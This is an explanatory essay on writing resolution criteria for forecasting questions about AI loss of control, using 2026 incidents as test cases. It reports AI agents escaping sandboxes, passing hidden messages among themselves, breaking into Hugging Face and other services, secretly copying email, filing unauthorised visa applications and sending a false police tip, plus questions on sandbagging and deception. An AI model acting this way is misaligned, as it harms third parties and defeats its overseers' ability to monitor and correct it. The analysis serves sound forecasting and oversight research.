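# What should settle a forecast about AI loss of control: the developer's admission, an official finding or credible reporting?

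## Why does a loss-of-control question need a named source of evidence?

A forecasting question asks how likely something is to happen by a stated date. People answer such questions on websites like Metaculus, where forecasters build a record of their accuracy, and on prediction markets like Polymarket, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if the answer turns out to be YES. Some of these questions now concern AI systems that slip out of their operators' control. These are harder to settle than most questions because very few people may know whether the event happened, and those people may have reasons to keep quiet.

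Every question of this kind has resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether it ends as YES or NO. Once the deadline passes or the event occurs, a resolver (a person, a panel, a vote or a program) applies those criteria, and the forecasts are then scored. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* begins with a naive rule under which a forecaster's score equals the probability she gave to the correct outcome, so an answer of 80% scores 0.8 after a YES and 0.2 after a NO. This rule rewards exaggeration. A person who believes 80% and reports p expects to score 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p, which is highest when she reports 100%. Under a "proper" rule, she gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. The Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, is proper. For the same person, the expected penalty is 0.8(1 − p)² + 0.2p², which is lowest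 at p = 0.8.

The outcome in that formula is the resolution, however, and the event affects the score only through it. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters therefore get their best expected score by reporting their honest probability that the resolver will enter a YES. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance, thinks only half of such events would become known by the deadline and sees no risk of a false alarm should answer 10%.

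For many subjects, the gap between what happened and what can be shown is too small to matter. Metaculus asks question writers for tangible, well-defined facts, and gives as a good example whether Brent crude would top $140 a barrel before May 2022. Its example of a bad question is "When will the United States collapse?" Loss of control falls between the two. It can be a definite fact about what a particular system did on a particular day, but people disagree about what the term covers, and the proof is usually on a private company's servers.

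### What counts as loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system strays so far beyond its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer prevent, limit or undo unwanted and unintended results. The operator's inability is hard for a resolver to establish, because whether an operator could have stopped a system is a counterfactual, and even the operator may not know the answer. A resolver can use logs to check whether the operator did stop it.

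A forecasting question works better if it defines loss of control as something logs can show. Here it means an AI system acting outside its authorised limits in a way its operators did not intend and, at the time, did not prevent. This keeps the first half of the think tank's definition and loosens the second, so fairly small mishaps qualify. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, found no consensus definition that policymakers could use and proposed three degrees instead: "deviation" for events that do some harm but are easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control for grave events that people could still contain, perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss of control for permanent ones, up to human extinction. Nobody could resolve a question about extinction if it happened. A question writer who cares only about serious cases has to add a threshold of harm.

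Whether an incident counts as loss of control can depend on the definition. On November 18, 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. A US Senate bill of September 2025, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise, covers any system that behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope, so it would probably include this case. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a technical paper on autonomous agents, excludes it because its definition requires an observable external effect. In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, added their own category, the "control incident", in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It applies when an agent takes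 "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, but the definition sets no threshold for "significant".

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026) studied whether outsiders could detect loss of control from open sources. It reported that nobody had yet confirmed a real-world incident against which to test its methods. It also cited 698 credible "scheming-related" incidents that a monitoring project, the Loss of Control Observatory, had collected between October 2025 and March 2026. The paper could therefore have supported either NO or YES on a question that asked only whether "AI loss of control" had occurred by that June.

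Even with the definition fixed, outsiders can see little of the evidence. An agent that rents a server without permission produces much the same network traffic as one that has permission. The difference is in its instructions, which the operator holds. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that many of the most telling traces, such as a model's telemetry and the internal logs of its calls to other software, are closed to the public, and that open sources alone cannot reveal loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Outsiders see even less when an agent runs on its owner's machines instead of in a commercial cloud.

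### From the event to the resolution

Several steps can separate a loss-of-control event from a YES resolution. The event occurs, someone detects it, recognises it as loss of control and discloses it, outlets report it, and the resolver accepts the evidence. Not every question depends on every step, since a leak can reach a newspaper without any announcement and some criteria don't involve the press. But if a step that a question does depend on fails, the question can't resolve YES, even if the event occurred.

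In an invented case, a question asks whether an AI agent at a large developer will act outside its authorised limits, against its operator's intention, before January 1, 2028, and requires both a company statement and coverage by a major outlet. In October 2027, an agent that tests billing software at a company called Calder finds a stored payment card, uses it to rent outside servers and keeps its own processes running there for nine days. Nobody told it to do this, so the true answer is YES.

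Suppose first that nobody notices. The rental charge is lost in a cloud bill of several million dollars, and the question resolves NO on January 1. Large developers do miss things, at least for a while. Hindustan Times dates the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to July 11–13, 2026, and OpenAI's detection of suspicious internal activity to July 19. One reason came up at a workshop that the US standards agency NIST held in May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may not capture changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent.

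Or an engineer at Calder does find the servers, files the matter as a badly stored password and closes the ticket. The question still resolves NO, because the engineer found the servers without recognising a loss of control. This may be the most underrated break in the chain, since it doesn't require anyone to hide anything. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) about its report, Tkeshelashvili remarked that some worrying behaviours already appear in live systems, where people often dismiss them as "glitches". Experts also classify the same facts differently. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that the AI safety community has largely read the year's incidents as a crisis for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*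 (2026) reports that industry critics blame many of the same events on lapses in the companies' security.

In the next case, Calder's safety team understands exactly what happened, but the company's lawyers ask for time. The statement appears in March 2028, after the question closed in January. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such episodes. The disclosure lag is the time from an event to the first public evidence that meets the criteria, and in 2026 it often ran to months. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that could not load a practice form, found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. Anthropic disclosed this in October. Another Anthropic model sent a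 false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website on July 18, and according to the Associated Press, the public learned of it on October 9, 83 days later.

Perhaps Calder does publish in time, but in one paragraph deep inside a long technical document, and no journalist reports it. The criteria would then not be met, because they required both a company statement and press coverage.

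The last failure happens when the resolver applies the criteria. A newspaper runs the Calder story on the word of two unnamed employees, and Calder declines to comment. The resolver may believe the story, but the criteria require a company statement, so the answer is NO. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a similar case, a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the US Department of Defense never gave the confirmation the criteria required, so the question resolved negatively.

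A chain of fairly reliable links can still miss many true events. If each of the five links after the event worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about 59% of true events would end in a YES. This figure is only an illustration, because real links are not independent and nobody has measured them.

### Two kinds of error

Every version of the Calder story ends in a false negative, meaning that the question resolves NO although the event occurred. This can happen even when the resolver makes no mistake, as in the North Korean case, where the resolver followed the criteria exactly and the criteria produced the wrong answer.

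A false positive is the reverse, a YES although the underlying event did not occur. Suppose instead that a hacker had planted instructions in a file that Calder's agent read, and the agent rented the servers because of those instructions. A reporter hears that an AI rented servers, and Calder's press office hurriedly confirms that the agent acted on its own. Yet the US agencies' definition would exclude the case. They count an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* interprets this as ruling out attacks through planted instructions. Someone has to examine the logs to tell whether the agent acted on its own or followed planted instructions, and news reports usually come out before that happens.

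Loose evidence also produces false positives. The Loss of Control Observatory, which relies on reports that users post on X, logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double its June total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). Such a count may be a reasonable way to track a trend, but a question that resolved on any single entry would rest on one user's account of one conversation.

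### Why elections and share prices are easier

A share price has almost no chain, because the exchange's record of trades is the price, so the source cannot miss or misread it. The same holds for other assets that trade on a public exchange, and Polymarket Guide's *Resolution Sources* names Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, among the single sources that can settle a market. An election has a short chain that is closely watched. Everyone knows the date, officials must publish a count, and the losing side has good reason to check it. The forum post on specification problems treats media reports as a good enough stand-in for the result of a presidential election, though it says the two sometimes differ.

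A lack of reports is also harder to interpret for a loss of control than for an election. If no outlet has named a winner weeks after an election, the delay itself is news. A resolver who enters NO because no outlet has reported a loss of control by the deadline cannot tell whether nothing happened, nobody looked, or somebody looked and decided to wait.

Metaculus' *question checklist* asks question writers whether, in naming a resolution source, they are trying to forecast that source more than the "true answer". The two coincide for a share price, but for loss of control they can differ at any step between the event and the report, so the writer has to decide which evidence will count. This evidence is called the resolution trigger, because the question resolves YES when it appears. There are three main candidates. A developer acknowledgment is a public, attributable statement by the company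 that built or ran the system that the event occurred. An official finding is a conclusion published by a regulator, court, security agency or other public body; opening an inquiry is not enough. Credible reporting means accounts by outlets that the question, or its resolver, accepts as reliable.

If the question writer names none of the three sources, the resolver has to choose one after the forecasters have committed themselves, perhaps during a public argument over whether the incident counts. The resolver is also unlikely to investigate. Under its *question writing* guidance, Metaculus rejects any question that would take its administrators more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, unless they judge it important enough to deserve the effort. An administrator could check in that time whether a named company has published a statement, but would need far longer to find out what an agent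 did on a private server and whether anyone had told it to.

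## What evidence do existing questions accept?

People have been able to forecast whether AI systems will escape their limits since at least the spring of 2023. Most of the questions are on Metaculus or on Manifold, a prediction market where people trade mainly in play money and often copy questions from Metaculus. Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* is a copy of Metaculus question 16014, which has a deadline of 2033. A Metaculus question with the same title (2024) has the same wording but a deadline at the end of 2024. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), question 34397, leaves "reported" out of its title and is answered with a date. Two more questions come from a Metaculus series on early signs of danger, and Manifold has both. One, copied as *AI Warning Signs*, is about an AI that scams somebody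 unprompted, and the other is about an AI that spreads itself across other people's computers.

Researchers wrote some of the other questions. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Its *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose study *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) contains the original. Individual Manifold users opened *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates*, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* and *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?*. The last question in the table, *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic sandbagging*, is about models that hide what they can do.

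The table gives each forecast's date because all of them predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

| Question | Evidence that gives a YES | Word that does the work | What a strict reader could dispute | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access before 2033 (Metaculus 16014) | A report, by nobody in particular | "reported" | Whether a model acts "independently" in a hacking test | 95% on November 14, 2025 |
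| The same before 2025 | The same | "reported" | The same | 5% in December 2024; resolved No |
| Unauthorised access, date wanted (Metaculus 34397) | The title names none | "gain" | Which date to enter | Median November 20, 2028, on November 24, 2025 |
| Self-replication onto 50 devices before 2030 | Credible sources, with evidence of a live copy | "according to" | Who can count the machines | No dated price |
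| Unprompted scam before 2030 | Credible sources, with confirmation that nobody ordered it | "confirmed" | Who confirms | 60% on July 25, 2025 |
| Access to high-risk systems by the end of 2045 | An official body, or major press citing one | "official report" | Whether the system was "deployed" and the breach "serious" | 60% on February 23, 2026 |
| AI able to "replicate and survive in the wild" by the end of 2025 | A public claim by Dario Amodei, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta | "claim" | Whether a passing remark is enough | No dated price |
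| Loss of control costing over $100 million in 2026 | Databases, filings, court documents or major press | "documented" | Whether the AI "directly" caused the loss | 25% on May 9, 2026 |
| "Rogue AI" incident by 2029 | Publicity, or the creator's private knowledge | "becomes public" | What the creator knows | 89% on July 12, 2025 |
| AI shut down for power-seeking by 2050 | Original: none named. Manifold: credible sources | "attempt"; "report" | Whether the behaviour must be the reason | 66% on May 17, 2025 |
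| Unprompted sandbagging by the end of 2027 | A statement by a lab or auditor, public or private | "confirm" | Whether anyone else can check it | No dated price |

The forecasts are weak evidence because sixteen people had answered question 34397 by late November 2025, and its median had moved by more than six months in ten days.

### What "reported" leaves open

The title of question 16014 doesn't specify who has to do the reporting, so a newspaper story or a company's blog post would fit. The background text equates "independently" with "without human guidance". As an example of AI merely helping human hackers, it describes a 2018 case in which an AI that controlled a network of hijacked computers helped a hacker reach TaskRabbit's data on more than three million users.

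There was a close match in the summer of 2026. *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), describes how OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's production systems "with no direct human instruction", and how Anthropic's models "gained unauthorized access" to three organisations. Both companies reported the episodes themselves, so the reporting is not in doubt. A strict reader would instead dispute whether the models acted "independently", because both episodes took place during cybersecurity evaluations in which people had set the models to hack other targets. The resolver would have to decide whether a model that goes beyond its hacking task is acting without human guidance, and no choice of source would settle that.

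The 2024 version resolved No, but that is weak evidence of how the resolver read "reported", because a YES was unlikely in the last three weeks of the year even on a generous reading. Metaculus forecasters gave question 16014 a 95% chance on October 21, 2024, and seven weeks later they gave the version ending that year 5%. These forecasts are consistent. If such events arrive at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). A 95% chance over the 8.2 years to 2033 makes λ about 0.37, which gives roughly 2% for the last 23 days of 2024, assuming that only new reports counted.

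Question 34397 avoids the word but has another problem, because it begins with "when" and so needs a date. Fortune (2026) reported on July 21 that OpenAI had described the same unreleased model escaping its internal sandboxes (closed test environments) during other tests. The model hadn't broken into another company in those cases, but the escapes fit "systems outside its designated environment" rather well. If the resolver counted one, the correct answer would be a date that OpenAI hadn't disclosed.

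An older Metaculus question, *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023), asks when people will first hear that someone used a program that lets a language model pursue a goal over many steps to do "significant real-world harm". The forecasters' median was May 5, 2024, but the question was still waiting for a resolution on November 14, 2025. Perhaps no report qualified, or perhaps nobody had decided how much harm is significant, and outsiders can't tell which.

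"Reported" can also mean reported by the developer alone. Manifold's *When will a Google AI system achieve an "Autonomy level 1"* settles "as reported by Google", whose own safety framework defines the level. A leak or a newspaper investigation wouldn't count there, though either might satisfy question 16014.

### Credible sources, and what they have to prove

Both AI Warning Signs questions rely on "credible sources" without listing outlets. A real-money market on whether Ali Khamenei would lose power as Iran's Supreme Leader, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, required "a consensus of credible reporting". One outlet's report probably wouldn't meet that standard. It might be enough for the AI Warning Signs questions, although "sources" is plural.

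The scam question requires more than a news story, though. The AI must have used deliberate deceit to take at least $500 from someone, outside any safety test, and "it must be confirmed" that nobody explicitly told it to scam people or break the law. The criteria don't specify who must confirm this, but they do say that logs of the model's written reasoning or an unambiguous pattern of behaviour can prove intent. A journalist can interview the victim and look at the bank transfer but usually can't see the agent's instructions, so a question that press coverage seems able to settle may have to wait for information from the operator. Matching accounts from many victims might avoid this problem by establishing a pattern.

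The self-replication question has a similar hidden requirement, but the missing evidence is spread over many computers. At least 50 devices must be involved, and at least ten must belong to someone else. At least one copy must also have run and replicated itself, so sending files that lie dormant on 50 machines doesn't count. Somebody would have to trace the copies from machine to machine, which is work for a security firm more than a newsroom. A newspaper could supply the credible report, but only after someone else had done the tracing.

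A small edit changed the evidence needed to settle a question about an AI shut down for power-seeking. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled generalist forecasters about events that would change their minds on the risk of extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters later rated this one among the five most informative. The original resolves YES if developers "attempt" to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it has shown behaviour such as hacking, taking over a bank account or spreading itself. It requires only that this happens, whereas the version on Manifold, where the FRI questions appear "only slightly edited", counts the attempt only if "credible sources report" it.

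That clause makes the question resolvable, since a resolver can't know about a shutdown that nobody mentions. It also makes a NO less informative, because a company quietly switching off a misbehaving model would count as a YES under the original wording but leave the Manifold version at NO. The forecasters who found the question so informative were rating the original wording.

Neither version specifies why the developers must have acted. Manifold's title refers to a shutdown "due to" power-seeking, but its criteria require only that the shutdown come "after" it. Under those criteria, the question would resolve YES if a model hacked something and the company retired it a year later to save money. It is also unclear whether "disable" covers pausing a model for two weeks and then restarting it.

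### When a company has to speak

The Amodei market accepts no outside evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told an interviewer that AI might be able to "replicate and survive in the wild" at some point between 2025 and 2028. The market would resolve YES if Amodei, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta publicly claimed that models had "sufficiently met this condition". A demonstration by independent researchers or an announcement from Google wouldn't have counted. A strict reader could argue that the market needed two claims, because its creator listed Amodei and the three companies as separate conditions without an "and" or an "or" between them.

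One trader commented that the condition about Amodei was the only reason not to bet the market down to zero. A bet on that condition is a forecast of what Amodei might say in an interview, and has little to do with whether a model could survive on stolen servers.

McCaslin and colleagues gave a question on deceptive AI more ways to resolve, all by 2030. An inquiry by the company, a government or an independent regulator could report that a leading lab's system acted, "or may have acted", deceptively. A panel of experts could conclude that a system which did at least $10,000 of damage was hiding its plans. Or a top lab could itself publicly report deceptive behaviour. The words "may have" make the inquiry route quite easy to satisfy, provided someone sees the inquiry, which the criteria don't require the company to publish.

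The sandbagging question is much stricter about language. Sandbagging means that a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The question covers five labs and four auditors, including METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute. One of the nine must state explicitly that a model underperformed and did so on purpose. If a lab wrote that its model "may have" held back, that would be an important acknowledgement, but it would not resolve the question YES. As of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found no unprompted case of sandbagging in more than 2,700 transcripts.

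Yet the same question can resolve on "credible private confirmation" from one of these organisations. This should reduce false negatives, because it counts events that a lab would admit in conversation but never publish. However, forecasters can't check the answer, and two resolvers with different contacts could resolve the question differently. "Confirmed" is also a problem when a question doesn't name who must confirm, as in Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"*, about stolen OpenAI model weights, which stood at 7% on September 9, 2026.

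### Official bodies and mixed lists

The MIT question is the only one in the table that requires a public authority's findings. A government, regulator, law-enforcement or security agency, or international organisation must describe the incident in an official report, or a major news organisation must be "clearly reporting those bodies' findings". A Reuters investigation based on leaked logs would therefore not be enough. An official body, or press citing one, must also call the breach serious or use equivalent language. The question covers only deployed systems and access that nobody explicitly ordered.

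People could argue over how the question applies to the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the online AI incident monitor kept by the OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, classes the attack as a disruption of critical infrastructure. Someone who had bet on YES could call that an official report, but someone who had bet on NO would point to the site's notice that its contents don't represent the OECD's official views, and to the label marking the summary as AI-generated. A stronger objection from the NO side is that OpenAI was still testing the models internally, so they weren't "deployed". The question makes an exception for tests that an official body later treats as genuine breaches, but only if the tests were on fake or simulated systems.

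The $100 million market's description, which its page attributes to an AI, lists incident databases, regulatory filings, court documents, financial disclosures and major news outlets as sources. It doesn't rank them, so the resolver has no rule for a case in which a newspaper estimates damages of $150 million and the company's accounts show $60 million. The deadline also favours news reports, because the incident must be "publicly documented" by December 31, 2026, and court documents and annual accounts covering a November incident would mostly appear in 2027. A loss also doesn't count if the system was "operating as designed", and perhaps only its designers could say whether it was.

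Other questions use looser verbs, such as "attribute". In October 2024, Metaculus had two questions on whether people would "widely" attribute a disaster or an attack on voting systems to an AI, so general opinion would settle them. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* required incidents to be directly attributed to a problem with the AI system or to its misuse. A trader quoted the words "directly and unambiguously" and replied that nothing would ever resolve YES.

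### When one person decides

The "rogue AI" market resolves YES if a major AI that nobody trained to cause harm causes or attempts significant harm, and this "becomes public". The creator added that private knowledge would also suffice if they could legally use it, though the title still includes the word "public". So traders might lose money on an event they cannot look up, while a creator bound by a confidentiality agreement might know the answer is YES but be unable to resolve the market that way. The creator also interprets "attempts" broadly. A chatbot that began advising people against installing security updates would count, which may explain some of the 89%.

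Another Manifold user gave up all discretion in a series of markets based on AI predictions in Forbes. Each market, including *Donald Trump and Elon Musk will have a messy falling-out*, resolves according to what the columnist, Rob Toews, later writes, even if the creator disagrees. The series includes a market on the first "real AI safety incident". One trader wanted to bet it down to 20% but held off because it relied on the author's own assessment. Another objected that a Tesla driving itself into a truck could already count. The rule prevents the creator, who may bet in the market, from deciding the outcome, but it leaves Toews alone to decide what counts as an incident.

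### Resolutions so far, and what gives a NO

Only two questions in the table have passed their deadlines, the 2024 access question and the Amodei market. The Amodei market was due to resolve NO on January 1, 2026, unless one of the listed parties had made the claim. The archived listings of the other questions can't show whether the July 2026 disclosures resolved any of them, because the latest dated listing is from May 9. For question 16014, at least, the disclosures have supplied the required reports, and the resolver would have to decide whether the "independently" condition is met.

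The conditions for a NO also need a strict reading, because they sometimes overlap with the conditions for a YES or leave a gap between the two. The self-replication question resolves YES if "according to credible sources" an AI has replicated itself, and NO if "no such event occurs". If an AI replicates itself but no credible source reports it, neither condition is met. The sandbagging question can resolve YES on a private confirmation but resolves NO if no confirmed instance "is reported", so a case that a lab admits only in private could satisfy both. The MIT question avoids this mismatch by resolving NO if nobody has "documented" a qualifying case by the deadline.

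## How would the incidents of 2026 have resolved under each trigger?

We can test the triggers on the events disclosed in 2026. Suppose that on July 1 a question writer had asked whether an AI system would break into another organisation's computers, outside its authorised limits and in a way its operator did not intend. Suppose she had written three versions, one requiring the developer's acknowledgment, one requiring an official finding, and one requiring a large news outlet to report such a break-in as fact. In every version, the break-in had to happen after July 1 and the evidence had to be public by the deadline.

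OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, so the correct answer was YES, and any version of the question that resolved NO at a later deadline gave a false negative.

### Six weeks of disclosures about Hugging Face

The intrusion of July 11–13 grew out of OpenAI's internal hacking tests. According to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, the agents gained access to the public internet on July 8, during these tests.

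Hugging Face was the first to go public, on July 16, with its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company blamed an autonomous AI agent system for the whole campaign and said it had reported the matter to law enforcement. It named no developer and said it did not know which model had powered the agents, but suggested either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had broken or a freely downloadable one that had none. Both guesses imply that a person had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the company wrote of an "attacker" throughout. A careful reader that day would have concluded that a criminal had used AI as a tool, which is not a loss of control.

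OpenAI does not seem to have suspected itself either. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists this under July 16.) An alert on July 19 led OpenAI's security staff to suspicious activity in the company's own research systems. The next day, they asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had found and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, so the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

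Also on July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) brought the story to a wide audience, still without naming the developer. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that a combination of its models had driven the intrusion, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable unreleased model.

Hugging Face published its post-mortem on July 27, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, although her article of August 26 gives July 29. The post-mortem gave the exact dates of the attack and counted roughly 17,600 actions. OpenAI added on July 28 that its models had also used four accounts on four other services, which it didn't name. On August 5, its staff described the incident at Black Hat, a security conference, and revealed that agents had been misbehaving since May.

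On August 26, OpenAI published its own account, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

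### The question at three deadlines

| Deadline | Developer acknowledgment | Official finding | Credible reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 18 | NO | NO | NO |
| July 31 | YES, from July 21 | NO | YES, from July 21 |
| August 31 | YES | NO | YES |

On July 18, five days after the intrusion ended, all three triggers give the wrong answer. OpenAI could not acknowledge an event it didn't know about. A law requiring companies to report quickly would not have helped, since a company can report only what it has noticed. The reporting trigger fails because no outlet could yet have known that the agents had acted against their operator's intention. The only first-hand public account came from the victim, whose statement doesn't count under any of the triggers.

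A looser question might have accepted Hugging Face's notice as a credible source. The resolver would then have had to decide whether anyone had ordered the attack. Because the notice pointed to a human attacker, a YES on July 18 would have been correct only by luck.

OpenAI had made its statement by July 31, but its wording could have made the forecast harder to resolve. The company called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and a security incident during model evaluation. It did not use the phrase "loss of control" or say plainly that nobody had intended the attack. Readers can infer that nobody had, because OpenAI described a test environment with restricted network access and models that went to extreme lengths to cheat on a test. Most resolvers would probably accept that inference. One who insisted on an explicit admission would have had to wait 36 more days for OpenAI's *The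 Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), where the company referred to "dangerous actions that no human directed".

Within hours, news outlets were using the language missing from OpenAI's statement. Fortune reported on July 21 that the models had escaped control, and Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, used the word "rogue" a day later. A question that required the phrase "loss of control", or something close to it, might therefore have resolved YES on press coverage and NO on OpenAI's own statement. But the outlets were describing OpenAI's announcement and had no separate evidence that the agents had acted on their own. If OpenAI had stayed silent on July 21, a question based on press coverage would probably have resolved NO as well.

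Press reports were less reliable on the details than on the main fact. On the day of the announcement, the headline of Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) blamed a single model, though OpenAI had described a combination of models. On July 29, Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) described "two autonomous OpenAI agents", apparently because OpenAI had named two models. Neither error would affect a simple YES or NO, but a question that required at least 100 agents would have looked like a clear NO on July 31 and a clear YES on August 31.

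A question about a second victim would have been harder to resolve. Forlini's July article credits Reuters with first reporting, on July 28, that an OpenAI agent had also accessed the systems of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. The next day, Hugging Face amended its post-mortem to say that Modal's infrastructure was intact and that the agent had entered something a Modal customer was running there. OpenAI's August report gives the same account. Whether this counts as breaking into another organisation's computers depends on whether the resolver goes by who owned the machines or who was renting them.

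On August 31, the official version still resolves NO, but only because the question requires a break-in. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had published a report on unsanctioned actions by AI agents in its own tests. The most serious case was a failed attempt to slip malicious code into someone else's project. If the question had covered any uninstructed action outside a system's limits, the official version could have resolved YES based on this report, even though the incident was unrelated to Hugging Face.

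The report by Wijk and colleagues also doesn't fit neatly under any of the three triggers. It is the best outside evidence on the intrusion, because they read the agents' transcripts, which outsiders can't normally see. Many agents had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. But METR and Redwood are not the developer, a public body or news outlets, so their findings would count only because the press covered them, as Forlini (2026) did that day in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

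OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, although they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment and did not see OpenAI's own report before publication.

### Earlier activity that came out in August

If the question had opened in the spring and asked about any action outside a system's limits, an event before the Hugging Face intrusion would have qualified. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on May 12, and by May 26 some had reached the internet without permission. A question that closed on June 30 should have resolved YES but would have resolved NO under all three triggers, because the public did not learn of this activity until August 5, 71 days after May 26.

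An internal OpenAI team had already noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the improvised message system. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. According to OpenAI's August post, the leaders who later handled the July 5 incident did not understand what the messages meant. In the chain from event to resolution, staff had detected the event, but those in charge had not recognised it.

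The secondary accounts of these dates don't quite match OpenAI's. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. OpenAI's report places the observation in May and the decision not to stop an evaluation a month later. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology, described the agents as already planning the hack in early May. It appeared on August 6, a day after the Black Hat talk and before OpenAI's report of August 26, which treats the May messages as earlier activity and starts the intrusion on July 8. A resolver who relied on the commentary to date the intrusion would have entered a date two months too early.

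Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the May account comparable to the one for July. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on July 7–13, and the incidents in training were outside their scope. Every trigger that fired for the May events, including the press reports, therefore rests on OpenAI's word.

### What public bodies had published by December

Officials were involved from the start, but none of the actions described here is a finding. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement when it published its notice. The FBI declined to comment to Forlini on July 29. By August 6, according to IST, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives had requested a briefing from OpenAI, and a group of state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. In *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on September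 10 that Senator Josh Hawley had given OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions.

The European Union moved at a similar pace. On August 29, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as a preliminary step before formal proceedings. In October, the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves. On October 14, the headline of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) already mentioned enforcement. The title of Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission was opening an investigation.

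In early December, however, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information". Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings in December or January. The companies' replies had arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Anyone who resolved a question from the October headlines would have been wrong even about whether a formal investigation had begun.

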